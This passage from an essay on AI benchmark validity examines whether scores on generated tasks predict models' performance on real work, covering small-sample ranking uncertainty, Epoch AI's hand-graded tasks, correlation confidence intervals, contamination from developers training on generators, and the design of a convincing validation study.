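This competition did not test generated tasks, and a model judge did the scoring, but it shows how uncertain a ranking can be when differences between models are removed. The teams differed only in their engineering, and 11 scenarios are too few to measure those differences. One scenario is worth 9.1 points, and a system that succeeds 55% of the time has a standard error of 15 points on such a test, so luck alone could easily change the teams' order. The 13 execution teams had only five different public scores. Choosing each team's best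 entry also favours lucky ones, which may partly explain why planning scores fell by 11.3 points on average in the hidden round.

Thirteen teams are too few to support the retrospective's conclusion that public execution scores carried no signal. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, puts the 95% interval at roughly −0.64 to 0.45 and calls the result only suggestive.

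### An index and hand-graded work

The outside criterion closest to actual employment comes from Epoch AI. Its staff gave models tasks they regularly do themselves, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work.

In the first comparison, in October 2026, benchmark scores were consistent with results on real tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on Epoch's index of benchmark results, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the same two models led on the real tasks, with an average of 65%. A month later their successors again roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2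 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

One match and one miss in two rounds can't settle much, and few of the index's many benchmarks are generated. But a single score can hide differences that matter for a job. In the October index, GPT-6 Astra led overall but trailed on software engineering, 164 to 167.

It is also debatable which results a benchmark should predict. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked the November models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, and put GPT-6.2 Astra first. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate to focus on fields where the best models are worth most. Epoch's tasks come from one small research organisation. Both sets consist of real work, but the better model on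 one is not the better model on the other, so a benchmark that perfectly predicted the results on one set would mispredict the other.

### How many models does a correlation need?

Testers can put a rough margin of error on a correlation *r* measured across *n* models by converting it to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and converting back. For SYNCR, *r* = 0.855 across 17 models gives *z* = 1.27 with a margin of 0.52, so *z* lies between 0.75 and 1.80 and the correlation between 0.64 and 0.95.

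| Comparison | Systems | Rank correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game2Real-Bench, games and real questions | 25 | 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| SYNCR and real temporal reasoning | 17 | 0.86 | 0.64 to 0.95 |
| AutumnBench and SWE-bench Verified | 6 | 0.89 | 0.26 to 0.99 |
| AutumnBench and AIME 2025 | 6 | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Competition, planning track | 20 | 0.69 | 0.36 to 0.87 |
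| Competition, execution track | 13 | −0.13 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

The two AutumnBench intervals overlap too much to show that AutumnBench predicts coding better than it predicts maths. The real intervals are probably wider, because the formula treats each model as an independent case. SYNCR's 17 models come from five series, and models in one series share much of their design and training, so they are not independent, just as items drawn from one template are not.

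### When developers train on the generator

As far as anyone knows, none of the models behind these correlations had trained on the generated tasks. A developer could train on such tasks at any time, and training just one model this way could remove most of a correlation. Suppose Qwen3's developer trained it on thousands of similar grid worlds, and it rose from last to first on AutumnBench while its coding ability stayed the same. The sum of squared rank differences with SWE-bench Verified would rise from 4 to 34, and the correlation would fall from 0.89 to 0.03.

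Training on generated tasks sometimes improves other skills, as the mixed results from Reasoning Gym showed. But the ranking of models on those tasks would hold elsewhere only if their other skills improved by roughly as much, which did not happen with the small model trained on IFEval-style rules. Hong and colleagues list training to the benchmark as one reason scores overstate usefulness, and compare it to teaching a student to the SAT.

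Liu and colleagues have released almost 24,000 solved items for training, drawn from the same 18 games as their benchmark. The test items are separate, so models cannot memorise the answers from the release. But the 0.935 correlation was measured on models that had not been trained on these games, and it may not hold for models that have.

### What a convincing study would look like

The first requirement is a criterion that people outside the benchmark's team would accept. Testers could draw tasks at random from a record of an organisation's past work and have experts grade the models' results without knowing which model produced each one. Two experts should grade some of the same results, because no benchmark can predict both experts' rankings of the models if those rankings differ.

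The study also needs more systems than the studies above had. With 50 systems and a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.88. The systems should come from many developers, and many should be of similar strength, since mixing very small and very large models makes almost any test look predictive. Each system should run with the same settings on both tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.3% on Game2Real-Bench without its thinking mode and 69.8% with it, a larger difference than most of those between models.

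The benchmark also has to predict the experts' grades better than an existing test that has little to do with the tasks, as GPQA has little to do with grid worlds. Otherwise it is only measuring general ability with extra work. If a benchmark claims to measure several skills, its score for each skill should predict the matching kind of work better than it predicts the other kinds, which the games' scores did not clearly do.

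Testers should publish their forecasts before the expert grades exist, preferably for unreleased models, and say in advance what result would count as failure. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* sets an example, although it aims to show that leaderboards predict badly. Among other conditions, its position fails if rankings on the original and shifted tasks correlate at 0.85 or more on at least two of three kinds of shift: unused scenarios, a different type of equipment, and rewordings of the same request. Another condition concerns how often a system in the top three drops out of the top five. This is closer to what a buyer wants to know than a correlation is, and a study could also report how much worse the benchmark's top-ranked system did than the best system available.

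To see whether training has weakened the link between scores on generated tasks and results elsewhere, the testers could keep some item families private and check whether any system ranks much higher on the public ones. They would have to repeat this as new models appear.

If 50 systems each attempted 100 real tasks and an expert needed an hour to grade each result, roughly the pace in OpenAI's GDPval, experts would spend 5,000 hours grading. That is about twenty times as long as it took people to write TravelPlanner's reference plans.
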